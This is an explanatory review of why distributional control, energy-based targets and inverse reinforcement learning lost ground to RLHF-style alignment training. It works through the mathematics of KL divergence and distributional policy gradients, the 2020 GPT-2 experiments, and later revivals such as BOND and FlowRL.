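# Why some alignment training methods were abandoned, and whether that was justified

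## The methods, the record of their decline, and what would count as a mistake

In alignment training, developers adjust a pretrained AI model to behave as people want. The dominant approach for language models is now to score the model's outputs and train it to earn higher scores. Three other approaches lost favour between about 2018 and 2023. Distributional control sets statistics for a model's output as a whole, such as requiring that half of its texts mention women. Energy-based targets describe the desired model by giving a weight to every possible text. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers people's goals from their behaviour. Parts of all three have come back since 2024, which raises the question of whether developers were right to pass them over.

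### The basic ideas

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). For example, if a model continues "The color of the sky" with "is" 90% of the time, and follows "is" with "blue" 50% of the time, it produces "is blue" 45% of the time. Training shifts these probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and the pretrained model it starts from the "base model" or "reference model".

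A reward is a number assigned to an output, and reward maximization means training a model to raise its average reward. In a policy gradient method, the developer samples texts from the model (the policy), scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that each text becomes more likely in proportion to its score. For a text x, the update is R(x)∇log π(x), where R(x) is the reward and π(x) is the policy's probability of writing x. Averaged over many samples, these updates point in the direction that raises the average reward. If harmless texts score 1 and toxic texts score 0, toxic texts become rarer, but the reward does not depend on whether the texts make sense or differ from one another. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the policy can degenerate into a single nonsensical,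 non-toxic sequence.

In distribution matching, the developer first writes down the distribution the policy should have, then trains the policy to approximate it. The difference between the two is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the target assigns one half each to "tea" and "coffee", and the policy only ever writes "tea". The forward KL averages log(target/policy) over the target's outputs, and it is infinite because the policy never produces "coffee". The reverse KL averages log(policy/target) over the policy's outputs, and it is only 0.69. If the policy instead assigns one third each to "tea", "coffee" and "soup", the reverse KL is infinite because the target never produces "soup", and the forward KL is 0.41. Training on the forward KL therefore favours policies that cover the whole target, while training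 on the reverse KL favours policies that stay inside it. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the corresponding risks, which are that the forward KL can spread a policy's probability over too many outputs and the reverse KL can make the policy collapse onto a few.

An energy-based model is a convenient way to write down a target distribution. Suppose the base model produces three texts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are about sport. Multiplying each probability by 1 if the text is about sport and by 0 if it is not gives weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Their sum, 0.5, is the partition function, Z, and dividing by it turns the weights into probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This filtered model is the base model restricted to texts that pass the check, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

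The same device can specify a statistic over all of a model's texts. *disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes only about sport and mentions a female character in half its texts. If only a fifth of the base model's sports texts mention one, multiplying the weight of those texts by four gives the two groups equal total weight. Korbak and colleagues noted that plain reward maximization cannot express this requirement, because it scores one text at a time. But for a real language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute exactly, and the weights alone offer no direct way to generate text. The developer therefore still has to train a policy to approximate the target.

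Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's behaviour when nobody can write one down. Suppose that people who owe a professor an apology send a polite message three times as often as a curt one. If people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as is commonly assumed, the polite message's reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The data fix only this difference, because adding ten to both rewards would predict the same choices. The developer then trains a policy on the inferred reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish this method from imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward, and from preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns the reward from people's comparisons between outputs.

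### The recipe that won, and the others beside it

Learning from comparisons became the standard under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations, train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the policy to raise the predicted reward. They subtract a KL penalty from that reward, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open-source training framework, states that the penalty is meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model. The algorithm for training the policy has changed several times. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) removes the incentive for large changes in any token's probability and uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. Direct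 preference optimization (DPO, 2023) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO, 2024) went back to sampling but dropped the critic. It draws several answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its score relative to the group, in standard deviations, is about 1.7 and the others' scores are about −0.6. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer instead of a reward model.

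The table compares the main dates, which come from the literature reviewed by Korbak and colleagues, Kruszewski and colleagues, and Sun and van der Schaar.

| Year | RLHF and its successors | Distributional control | Energy-based targets | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Rewards from human comparisons; PPO; KL penalties for sequence models | | | Two adversarial methods for learning from demonstrations, GAIL and AIRL |
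| 2019 | Human feedback and a KL penalty combined on language models | | Distributional policy gradients (DPG), an algorithm for fitting a language model to such a target | Rewards inferred from ranked demonstrations |
| 2020 | RLHF for summarization | | | A method for learners that cannot interact with their environment |
| 2021 | | First general framework, with gender balance as a test case | Targets for code that compiles | |
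| 2022 | RLHF for following instructions | | Targets for models that answer prompts; a variance-reduction technique for DPG | |
| 2023 | DPO | The *disco* toolkit | An extension of DPG to many other divergences | |
| 2024 | GRPO | | *BOND*, which matches a different kind of explicit target | |

Most of the work on distributional control appeared between 2021 and 2023, just as RLHF was taking over, so its "decline" was mainly a failure to spread beyond the people who developed it rather than an end to research. The history of IRL starts earlier and is less clear-cut. Comparisons were already competing with demonstrations as a source of rewards in 2017, and language-model developers settled on comparisons.

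### What laboratories said they used

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gave the first widely influential recipe. The researchers used RLHF with PPO, and human raters preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result gave other developers a strong reason to copy the method. Korbak and colleagues listed two other papers from the same year that used KL penalties. In 2024, Sessa and colleagues described pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as the general pattern for leading models, with Gemini and GPT-4 as examples.

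Later records show much the same pattern with newer methods. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes modern recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Pan looked for 13 recent methods that at least three open-source training frameworks included. In six of the reports, the developers state that they used at least one. These methods are mostly refinements of policy gradient training, such as different limits on how far probabilities may change. This is good evidence of how the prevailing methods developed, but weaker evidence of what laboratories left out, because Pan did not search for distributional control or IRL, and some reports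 disclose very little. The report for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, gives no detail on the methods Pan was looking for.

The decline is less clear at two laboratories. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND as part of the reinforcement learning stage, along with distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and ground-truth rewards for mathematics. BOND is based on drawing N answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Sessa and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the answers kept this way and trained the policy to match it, so that a single sample could replace N. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes its approach as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

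DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, went further in one respect by replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes first training specialist models with GRPO, then training a single policy to match the output distributions of more than ten specialist teachers, using the reverse KL on the policy's own samples. DeepSeek calls this second stage on-policy distillation. It also fits the definition of distribution matching, since the teachers supply explicit target distributions. The pipeline still uses reward maximization to train the teachers.

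In the published record, the main recipes from 2022 onwards centred on RLHF and its successors. None of the laboratory recipes described here includes distributional control in the strict sense, which sets a target for the statistics of the whole set of outputs. But the broader claim that laboratories gave up distribution matching has been false since at least 2025.

### "Lost favour" or "abandoned"

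Major laboratories probably did not abandon distributional control, because there is little sign that they ever adopted it for their main models. The work stayed concentrated around Naver Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory whose staff and former interns wrote several of the papers in the table. They did not give it up either, and in 2023 Kruszewski and colleagues released *disco* to make the techniques easier to use. They blamed "complex, disconnected code" for the techniques' limited adoption.

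Pan's data allow a rough check on that diagnosis, though they come from a later period. Of 1,598 papers proposing a general reinforcement learning method for language models between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 led to an implementation in any of seven open-source frameworks. In the comparison for 2025, training code had been released equally often for implemented and unimplemented methods, at 44 percent. The implemented methods were more likely to have been tested on models of 30 billion parameters or more (41 against 10 percent) and to adjust an existing formula (29 against 9 percent). Distributional control had neither advantage. The *disco* demonstrations used small models such as GPT-2 small, and the method requires the developer to specify and fit a target before training the policy. Pan does not present these associations as causes, but they suggest that better code alone might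 not have been enough.

The same study shows that we can infer little from a method's absence. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. For 1,500 of them, Pan found no public thread in any framework that linked the paper or gave its identifier or full title. A further search by method name found mentions of only 13 of those 1,500. If the years before 2023 were at all similar, most methods that failed to spread did so without anyone examining them and finding them inadequate.

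For the other two families, "abandoned" is misleading for a different reason. Developers kept the central idea of IRL, learning a reward from evidence about what people want, but replaced demonstrations with comparisons as the evidence. Zeng and colleagues and Sun and van der Schaar both treat RLHF as closely related to IRL. Energy-based targets survived in a less visible form. Korbak and colleagues proved that the optimum of the standard KL-penalized objective is such a target, though developers mostly stopped choosing the target explicitly.

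The clearest case of outright removal in these records is the KL term, a part of the method that prevailed, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model. Pan found that four of the 13 large-model reports had removed it, and TRL, a widely used framework, now sets its coefficient to zero by default.

### Five explanations

There are five main explanations for why the three families lost ground:

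- The methods had a fundamental flaw that better engineering could not remove, such as the inability of IRL to tell apart rewards that predict the same behaviour.
- The objectives were sound, but noisy gradient estimates and awkward software made the methods perform worse than they needed to.
- The methods cost too much computing time or memory for what they delivered.
- The benchmarks of the period measured average quality, so they gave little credit for diversity or for getting the statistics of a model's outputs right.
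- The winning methods absorbed the useful parts, and developers lost little by dropping the rest.

These explanations can all be true to some degree, and their relative importance may differ for each family of methods. A flaw in IRL, for example, would be no reason to drop distributional control. Developers were correct to move on if the first explanation is right, but they may have been looking at the wrong numbers if the fourth is.

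### What would count as a mistake

Dropping a method could be justified in the sense that it was reasonable at the time, given what developers knew, what they wanted from their models and what else they could have done with the same staff and computers, or in the sense that it was right in hindsight, given what researchers have learned since. A decision can be justified in one sense but not the other. A developer who saw a method fail in 2021 may have had good reason to drop it, even if someone fixed the fault a year later. Another may have followed fashion and ignored good results, but happened to drop a method that would not have worked out.

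*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 51 algorithms, varying only the loss function and keeping the code, training data and model family fixed. Eight of them were tested on school mathematics problems at four model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their ranking changed with size. Mathematics problems are a narrow test, and the sizes are modest by current standards. But if rankings can change within that range, early experiments on small models were a poor guide to how well a method would work on large ones, whether it had looked weak or strong.

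Revivals are the best evidence available on the hindsight question, but it is easy to read too much into them. Sometimes an old algorithm returns nearly unchanged and works, which suggests that the original obstacle was cost, scale or a fixable fault. More often an idea returns inside a new algorithm. BOND, for example, brings back an explicit target distribution but does not use DPG, and its target comes from a reward model's ranking of answers, with no constraint on the statistics of the whole set. Its success supports distribution matching as a goal, but is weak evidence about whether the laboratories of 2021 should have used the algorithm available then. They may have been right to wait for a better one. Later versions may also depend on things that did not exist earlier. DeepSeek's distillation stage, for instance, needs more than ten strong specialist models to learn from.

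A fair standard therefore has two parts. Dropping a method was unreasonable if the people who dropped it had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that it would serve their purposes better than the alternative they chose. Dropping it was wrong in hindsight if later work shows that the method, or a version within reach at the time, would have given them something valuable that they went without. A revival that depends on much larger budgets or on models from 2026 does not by itself show that the decision was wrong in hindsight.

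## How distributional control works and what its first tests showed

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), the first general form of distributional control.

### From desired averages to a target

The developer begins with features, which are functions that take a text and return a number. A feature φ might return 1 if a text mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, or it might return a classifier's score. For each feature, the developer states the average it should have over the model's outputs. Requiring a yes-or-no feature to average 1 means that every text must have it, which Khalifa and colleagues call a pointwise constraint. They call a required average of 0.5 a distributional constraint, since no single text can meet or break it. A hybrid specification combines the two, for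 example by requiring that every biography describe a scientist and that half describe women.

Many distributions have the required averages, but some of them are useless. For example, a model that alternates between two memorized biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, is balanced by gender but can't write anything else. GDC therefore selects the distribution p that has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, a, among those that meet the constraints. It treats the base model as the best available standard of fluent and varied text because open-ended writing has no correct answers to compare with.

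The solution always has the same form:

P(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x))

Here λ holds one coefficient per feature, and λ·φ(x) is the sum of the features multiplied by their coefficients. P is an energy-based model, and dividing it by Z gives p. Tulsiani's *Information and Coding Theory* (2025) derives the formula with Lagrange multipliers. For one feature, the problem is to minimize Σ p(x) log(p(x)/a(x)) while keeping Σ p(x)φ(x) at the desired average and Σ p(x) at one. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero shows that log(p(x)/a(x)) must equal a constant plus λφ(x). Taking exponentials gives the formula, and the constant becomes the factor 1/Z. Two texts with the same features therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

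Suppose that 10% of the base model's texts have a feature and the developer wants 50%. The right coefficient, λ = ln 9 (about 2.2), multiplies the weight of each text with the feature by 9. The total weight is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and half of it belongs to texts with the feature. After division by 1.8, each of those texts is five times as probable as before, and every other text is 5/9 as probable. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(5/9), or about 0.51 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). Requiring the feature in every text would raise the divergence to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

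### Why there is only one solution

Khalifa and colleagues base the proof on a textbook result in Csiszár and Shields's *Information Theory and Statistics* (2004). Suppose two distributions met the constraints and tied for the smallest divergence from the base model. An equal mixture of them would also meet the constraints, because its average for each feature would be the same as theirs. But KL divergence is strictly convex, so the mixture would be closer to the base model than either of them, which rules out a tie. A solution exists as long as at least one distribution meets all the constraints.

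Csiszár and Shields also prove an identity that resembles Pythagoras's theorem. For any distribution c that meets the constraints, KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) + KL(p, a). Any other distribution that meets them therefore diverges from a by more than p does, and the excess equals its divergence from p. In the example above, let the feature be that a biography describes a woman, and suppose that a tenth of the base model's biographies of women describe athletes. A policy that reached 50% by making all its biographies of women about athletes, while leaving the relative probabilities otherwise unchanged, would diverge from the base model by 1.66 nats. The balance that the developer asked for accounts for 0.51 of these, and the unrequested restriction to athletes accounts for the other 1.15.

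Pointwise constraints require a feature to appear in 100% of samples, which no finite λ can achieve exactly. When all the constraints are pointwise, Khalifa and colleagues use the filtered model instead. For hybrid specifications, they use the exponential form with coefficients large enough to bring the pointwise features as close to 100% as needed.

### Fitting the coefficients

When several features overlap, λ is harder to find than in the example, so Khalifa and colleagues estimated it by self-normalized importance sampling. For their distributional tests, they drew 20,000 texts from the base model and computed the features φ(x) of each. For any candidate λ, each text has the weight exp(λ·φ(x)), and the weighted average of a feature estimates its average under the target. If 100 texts in a sample of 1,000 have the feature, then λ = ln 9 gives them a total weight of 900, the same as the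 other 900 texts, and the estimate is 50%. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z. Gradient descent adjusts λ until the estimates are close to the desired averages. This stage takes little compute because it uses the same sample for every candidate λ and doesn't change the language model.

The estimate of λ can still be inaccurate. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 texts will appear about twice in a sample of 20,000, which is very little to base an estimate on. Khalifa and colleagues also stopped adjusting λ once the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single constraint, this tolerance allows a miss of up to ten percentage points, so a requirement of 50% could become a target of just over 40% before policy training began.

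### Training a policy towards the target

P cannot generate text, so the developer trains a policy to approximate it. The algorithm for this, distributional policy gradient (DPG), comes from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. They minimize the forward KL from the target p to the policy π. Since p is fixed, this amounts to minimizing the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log π(x). Its gradient is

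−Σ p(x) ∇log π(x)

which would be easy to estimate with samples from p. There are none, so the developer samples from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference. Multiplying and dividing by q(x), and writing p(x) as P(x)/Z, turns the gradient into

−(1/Z) E[ (P(x)/q(x)) ∇log π(x) ], with x drawn from q

The correction is valid if q can produce every text that p can. In each step, the developer draws a text from q and changes the parameters to make that text more likely, scaling the change by the weight P(x)/q(x). The factor 1/Z scales every step equally, so the developer can include it in the learning rate.

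The update looks like the policy gradient update R(x)∇log π(x), with P(x)/q(x) in place of the reward. If the reward were P(x) alone, the best policy would put all its probability on the single text with the highest P(x). DPG avoids this by dividing by q(x), which lowers a text's weight as the proposal produces it more often. In the 10% example, texts with the feature start with a weight of 9 and the others with a weight of 1. Once the policy matches the target and serves as its own proposal, every text has a weight of 1.8. The updates then average to zero, so the policy stops moving on average, though individual batches still push it in random directions. Korbak and colleagues later reduced this noise by subtracting Z from each weight.

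Parshakova and colleagues first tried sampling from the policy as it trained, but training had difficulty converging, probably because the sampling distribution kept changing. They then sampled from a fixed proposal, replacing it with the current policy only when that policy had improved on validation data. They tested this with a small recurrent network on artificial strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a certain pattern, a problem far simpler than natural language. Here they could also sample directly from the target, so they compared DPG with training on those samples. DPG's cross-entropy was within 2% of this standard on average, at every size of training set. With only 500 training strings, its policies produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial model.

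Khalifa and colleagues had no validation data for their targets, so they replaced the proposal whenever the policy had a lower estimated KL from the target. This estimate needs only the samples already drawn for training. The average of P(x)/q(x) over them estimates Z, and a similar weighted average estimates the divergence. They called the result KL-adaptive DPG. Adaptation matters most for rare features. If one text in 10,000 contains a required word, a batch of 2,048 texts from the base model will contain 0.2 such texts on average, and all the others will have a weight of zero. A better proposal produces more texts with nonzero weight. Khalifa and colleagues tested this by requiring the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", with three random seeds for each. Adaptive versions converged faster than a version with a fixed proposal, and their advantage was larger for rarer words.

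### What a reward on single outputs cannot express

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and 0 for each biography of a man. The average reward rises in a straight line with the share of women, so it is highest at 100%. Reversing the rewards makes 0% the best result, and equal rewards make every share equally good. No choice of fixed rewards makes 50% the single best result. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes the obvious workaround of rewarding the under-represented group and stopping training when the balance is right. This method is hard to extend to several constraints, because they would all have to reach their targets at the same moment.

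A KL penalty weakens the objection, because KL-penalized training also has a target distribution as its optimum. With a penalty coefficient of 1, a reward of 2.2 for the feature would give the same 50% target as in the example. But the developer would first have to find the value 2.2, which depends on the base model's statistics. GDC's fitting stage finds this value, so distributional control is partly a way of choosing rewards.

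The difficulty persists with newer models and algorithms. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, prompted the open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to sample from a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. It gave heads a probability of 67.8%, although in their tests its descriptions of the target distribution were usually correct. The best training-free method they tried removed only 19% of the error. Scoring a whole group of answers by how well it matches the target does not work with GRPO either, because every answer then gets the same score and subtracting the group's average leaves no training signal.

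Their solution scores each answer by how rare its outcome is among the other answers in the group, compared with the target. If the target is a fair coin and three of four answers are heads, the tails answer scores 2 × (1/2 − 0) = 1, and each heads answer scores 2 × (1/2 − 2/3), or about −0.33. Training on these scores lowered the probability of heads for the biased coin from 67.8% to 4.1%. The method needs a finite list of outcomes with known target probabilities, so it applies to fewer cases than GDC. Still, the result confirms that what was missing was information about the other outputs.

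### The 2020 experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They ran 17 pointwise experiments. Nine required every text to contain a particular word, four required at least one word from a topical list such as "kitchen" or "politics", and four required a classifier to give the text a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". The nine words ranged from "US", which appeared in 7 of every 1,000 texts from GPT-2, to "amusing", which appeared in 6 of every 100,000. The texts were only 25 to 40 tokens long. Each training run used two V100 graphics processors, and the longest took about 72 hours.

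The tests compared distributional control with three other methods. The first was REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, with a reward of 1 for meeting the constraint. The second was REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward, and the third was PPO with a KL penalty, which RLHF later made standard. Khalifa and colleagues measured diversity with Distinct-1, which falls when words repeat within a text, and Self-BLEU, which rises when different texts share phrases.

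Plain REINFORCE soon met the constraints almost perfectly, but its texts degenerated into strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". When P(x) was the reward, the policy for "very positive" produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. PPO with a KL penalty met the constraints slightly more often than GDC on average, but two sentences made up 7,978 of its 10,000 samples in the "very positive" experiment, and its samples similarly lacked diversity in five of the 17 experiments. GDC had the best diversity scores overall and stayed closest to GPT-2, but did not reach 100% on the constraints.

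The comparison with PPO matters most for the later history, but it has weaknesses. GDC trained on batches of 2,048 texts and the other methods on batches of 256, so GDC used eight times as many samples over the same number of updates. Khalifa and colleagues list only one configuration for PPO, and a stronger penalty might have prevented some of the collapses. In a conference talk, they described the KL divergence from the target p as the most telling measure. GDC did best on it by a wide margin, but it was the only method trained directly on that quantity. The diversity results are better evidence, because no method trained on those scores.

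A smaller comparison tested GDC against two other ways of steering a model. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations as it generates text, and CTRL is a model about 14 times larger than GPT-2 that responds to control codes. When the target was positive text and all three used the same sampling settings, GDC succeeded 56% of the time, PPLM 52% and CTRL 28%. CTRL reached 78% with the settings its developers recommended. For negative text, GDC had the highest rate at 51%, and CTRL's best result was 44%.

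For the distributional and hybrid experiments, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. The resulting base model wrote about women only 7.4% of the time.

| Experiment | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender balance | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Mix of professions | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
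| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports only, balanced | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art only, balanced | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business only, balanced | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science only, balanced | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
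| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every figure moved in the right direction, and a single procedure could raise some features while lowering others. But the policies mostly fell well short of the specified targets. In the simplest test, GDC closed about two thirds of the gap between the initial 7.4% and the 50% target. It did worst on science, the rarest of the professions. These experiments did not compare GDC with any other method, because the goal could not be expressed as pointwise rewards. They showed that distributional control was possible, but not whether a method requiring less computation, such as fine-tuning on a balanced set of biographies, would have done as well.

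### Where the shortfall came from

Khalifa and colleagues thought GPT-2 itself might be part of the problem. They drew a million texts from it, which took about two days, and kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing". They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these and used 500 for validation. The validation loss was lowest when 56% of the model's outputs contained the word, and further training raised that share only by overfitting. They concluded that the architecture might have trouble learning to include a given word somewhere in a text, but said a much larger training set might have helped. In a later summary, *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control* (2021), Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa also suggested that meeting constraints might conflict with staying close to the base model.

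The target meets the constraints exactly and is as close to the base model as they allow, but a trained policy can fall short of it. Kruszewski and colleagues later showed this with the *disco* toolkit by repeating the "amazing" test with different batch sizes and the same total number of samples. With small batches, a decent share of the texts contained the word, but the divergence from the target was large enough to indicate a damaged model. With batches of 4,096, 57% of the texts contained the word and the divergence was 1.47 nats. The researchers then added quasi-rejection sampling, which draws texts from the trained policy and discards many of those it produces too often relative to the target. This raised the share to 100% and cut the divergence to 0.08 nats.

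The drawback was that only one text in ten survived, so each usable text required generating about ten. This would be hard to accept in an application with many users. Still, the result is evidence against a fundamental flaw in the objective. The target distribution was sound and reachable, but the method failed to train a policy that could produce it in one attempt.

Before *disco*, the laboratory's code repository, *Generative Distributional Control*, kept the code for three papers in separate directories. With *disco*, a developer can load a base model, list features with their desired averages, and start training in a few lines of Python. The toolkit also works with models that respond to prompts. In one demonstration, Kruszewski and colleagues trained T5-small, a small summarization model, to mention at least four named entities, all from the source text. Its summaries then included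 45% of the entities in the reference summaries, up from 26%, and a standard measure of overlap with those references improved slightly, from 0.257 to 0.268.

### What the tests left open

Researchers noticed GDC, and Khalifa and colleagues gave an oral presentation of the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. But the experiments offered little guidance to a developer choosing a method for a large assistant at that time. They used GPT-2 small, which had less than a thousandth as many parameters as the existing GPT-3. Training also used no prompts, and an assistant has to respond to prompts.

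*disco* later supported controlling averages over a whole set of prompts, but this leaves a fairness problem. The target multiplies the odds of a feature by the same factor for every prompt. A model that mentions women far more often in stories about nurses than in stories about engineers would therefore keep much of that difference, even if the overall share were exactly 50%.

The features were hand-made and crude. Khalifa and colleagues used the share of female pronouns to classify a biography as being about a woman, and short word lists to recognize professions. One sampled biography introduces "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" and continues with "he", a confusion that counting pronouns cannot detect. Counting pronouns also doesn't measure how the biographies portray women.

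The largest omission was human preference data. No human raters compared GDC's outputs with those of other methods, and none of the features came from human judgments of quality. A developer could have used a reward model's score as a feature, but would then have had to choose a target average for that score. For a trait such as helpfulness, where more is usually better, there is no obvious target.

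## The view that noisy gradients and faulty engineering were to blame

The policies that Khalifa and colleagues trained fell well short of their targets, although the targets were sound. One explanation of the decline is therefore that distribution matching was a good idea with poor algorithms. On this view, DPG gave noisy estimates of the right update and lacked tools that reinforcement learning researchers had used for decades, and other developers judged the idea by results that better engineering would have improved. The best evidence is that researchers have twice found a technical fault in a distribution-matching method, fixed it easily and got better results. Both cases involve explicit target distributions, so they provide little evidence about IRL.

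### Why DPG's updates are noisy

DPG estimates each update from a batch of sampled texts, and gradient variance is how much this estimate changes from one batch to the next. Each text counts in proportion to its weight, P(x)/q(x). Suppose the developer requires the word "amazing", which appears in about 1 in 10,000 of the base model's texts, and uses the base model as the proposal, q. Texts with the word have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0. The chance that a batch of 256 contains at least one text with the word is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%. About 39 in 40 batches therefore provide no information about how to meet the constraint, and the rest push the policy towards whichever texts with the word were sampled.

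The average weight in a batch estimates Z, which is 0.0001 here. With 256 samples, the estimate's standard deviation is more than six times Z. Reducing it to a tenth of Z would take about a million samples per update. Better proposals ease the problem later in training, but the first improvements still depend on the few batches that contain the word.

A second kind of noise is the random movement that remains near the target. There, all the weights are close to Z, and the updates cancel out on average but not within a single batch.

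### The baseline

Korbak and colleagues dealt with this second kind of noise by borrowing the baseline from reinforcement learning. A baseline is a quantity subtracted from the reward to lower gradient variance without changing the average update, and the usual choice is the policy's average reward. In DPG, P(x)/π(x) takes the place of the reward, and its average over the policy's texts is Σ π(x) P(x)/π(x) = Σ P(x) = Z. The update for a sampled text becomes

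[P(x)/π(x) − Z] ∇log π(x)

The proof that this adds no bias is short. On average, the subtracted term contributes

Z Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Z Σ ∇π(x) = Z ∇ Σ π(x) = 0

since the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. If the texts come from a separate proposal q, the baseline is Zπ(x)/q(x). Averaging over q cancels the q(x) and gives the same sum. Z is also easier to estimate than an average reward. It does not depend on the policy, so the developer can pool estimates from every batch so far, whereas the average reward changes after each update.

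In the earlier example of raising a feature from 10% to 50%, the initial weights were 9 and 1 and Z was 1.8. Without a baseline, DPG also raises the probability of texts that lack the feature, only less strongly. Subtracting Z as a baseline changes the weights to 7.2 and −0.8, so DPG lowers the probability of those texts directly. Once the model matches the target, the baseline makes every update zero.

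How much the baseline helps depends on how far training has progressed. For a pointwise constraint, suppose that a share s of the policy's texts meet it and that the policy matches the target in every other way. The texts that meet the constraint then have a weight of Z/s and the rest have a weight of 0, so the baseline lowers the mean squared weight by the fraction s. This reduction is 0.01% when 1 text in 10,000 meets the constraint, 50% when half do, and 90% when nine in ten do. The baseline therefore barely helps with the shortage of useful texts at the start of training, and most of its benefit comes later.

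Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on ten tasks with GPT-2 small. Six had pointwise constraints: the word "amazing", the word "WikiLeaks" (found in about 1 in 100,000 texts), two topical word lists, positive sentiment, and negative sentiment. Two had distributional constraints, one on gender and one on the shares of four topics, and two combined a required topic with gender balance. The baseline kept the policies closer to both the target and the base model, and the policies met the constraints slightly more often.

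The baseline's effect was much larger with small batches. The researchers repeated the "amazing" task and the four-topic task with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 texts. At a batch size of 256, the version with a baseline put "amazing" in half of its texts after a million samples, and the version without one never reached that rate. At a batch size of 2,048, the version with a baseline needed four times as many samples but about half as many updates.

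The batch-size comparison gives a clear result, but it covers only two tasks on one small model, and Korbak and colleagues reported no error bars, though they said that differences between random seeds were negligible. Still, it strongly supports the engineering view of the method as it stood in 2020. Baselines had been standard in reinforcement learning since at least the early 1990s, so Khalifa and colleagues could have used one. Korbak and colleagues also named other tools that nobody had yet brought over to DPG, including a learned value function and limits on the size of each policy update, as in PPO. The first experiments on distribution matching therefore tested an unfinished algorithm, which made them a weak basis for judging the approach.

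### FlowRL and the learned partition function

The second fault appeared in a revival. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained language models on mathematics and code by matching a distribution instead of maximizing reward. They drew on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a family of methods for producing objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. For a prompt, FlowRL's target gives each answer y the weight

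π_ref(y) exp(βr(y))

where π_ref is the base model, r is the reward and β controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. This has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalized reward maximization, so the novelty lies mainly in how FlowRL approaches the target. It minimizes a squared error called the trajectory balance loss:

[log Z + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − βr(y)]²

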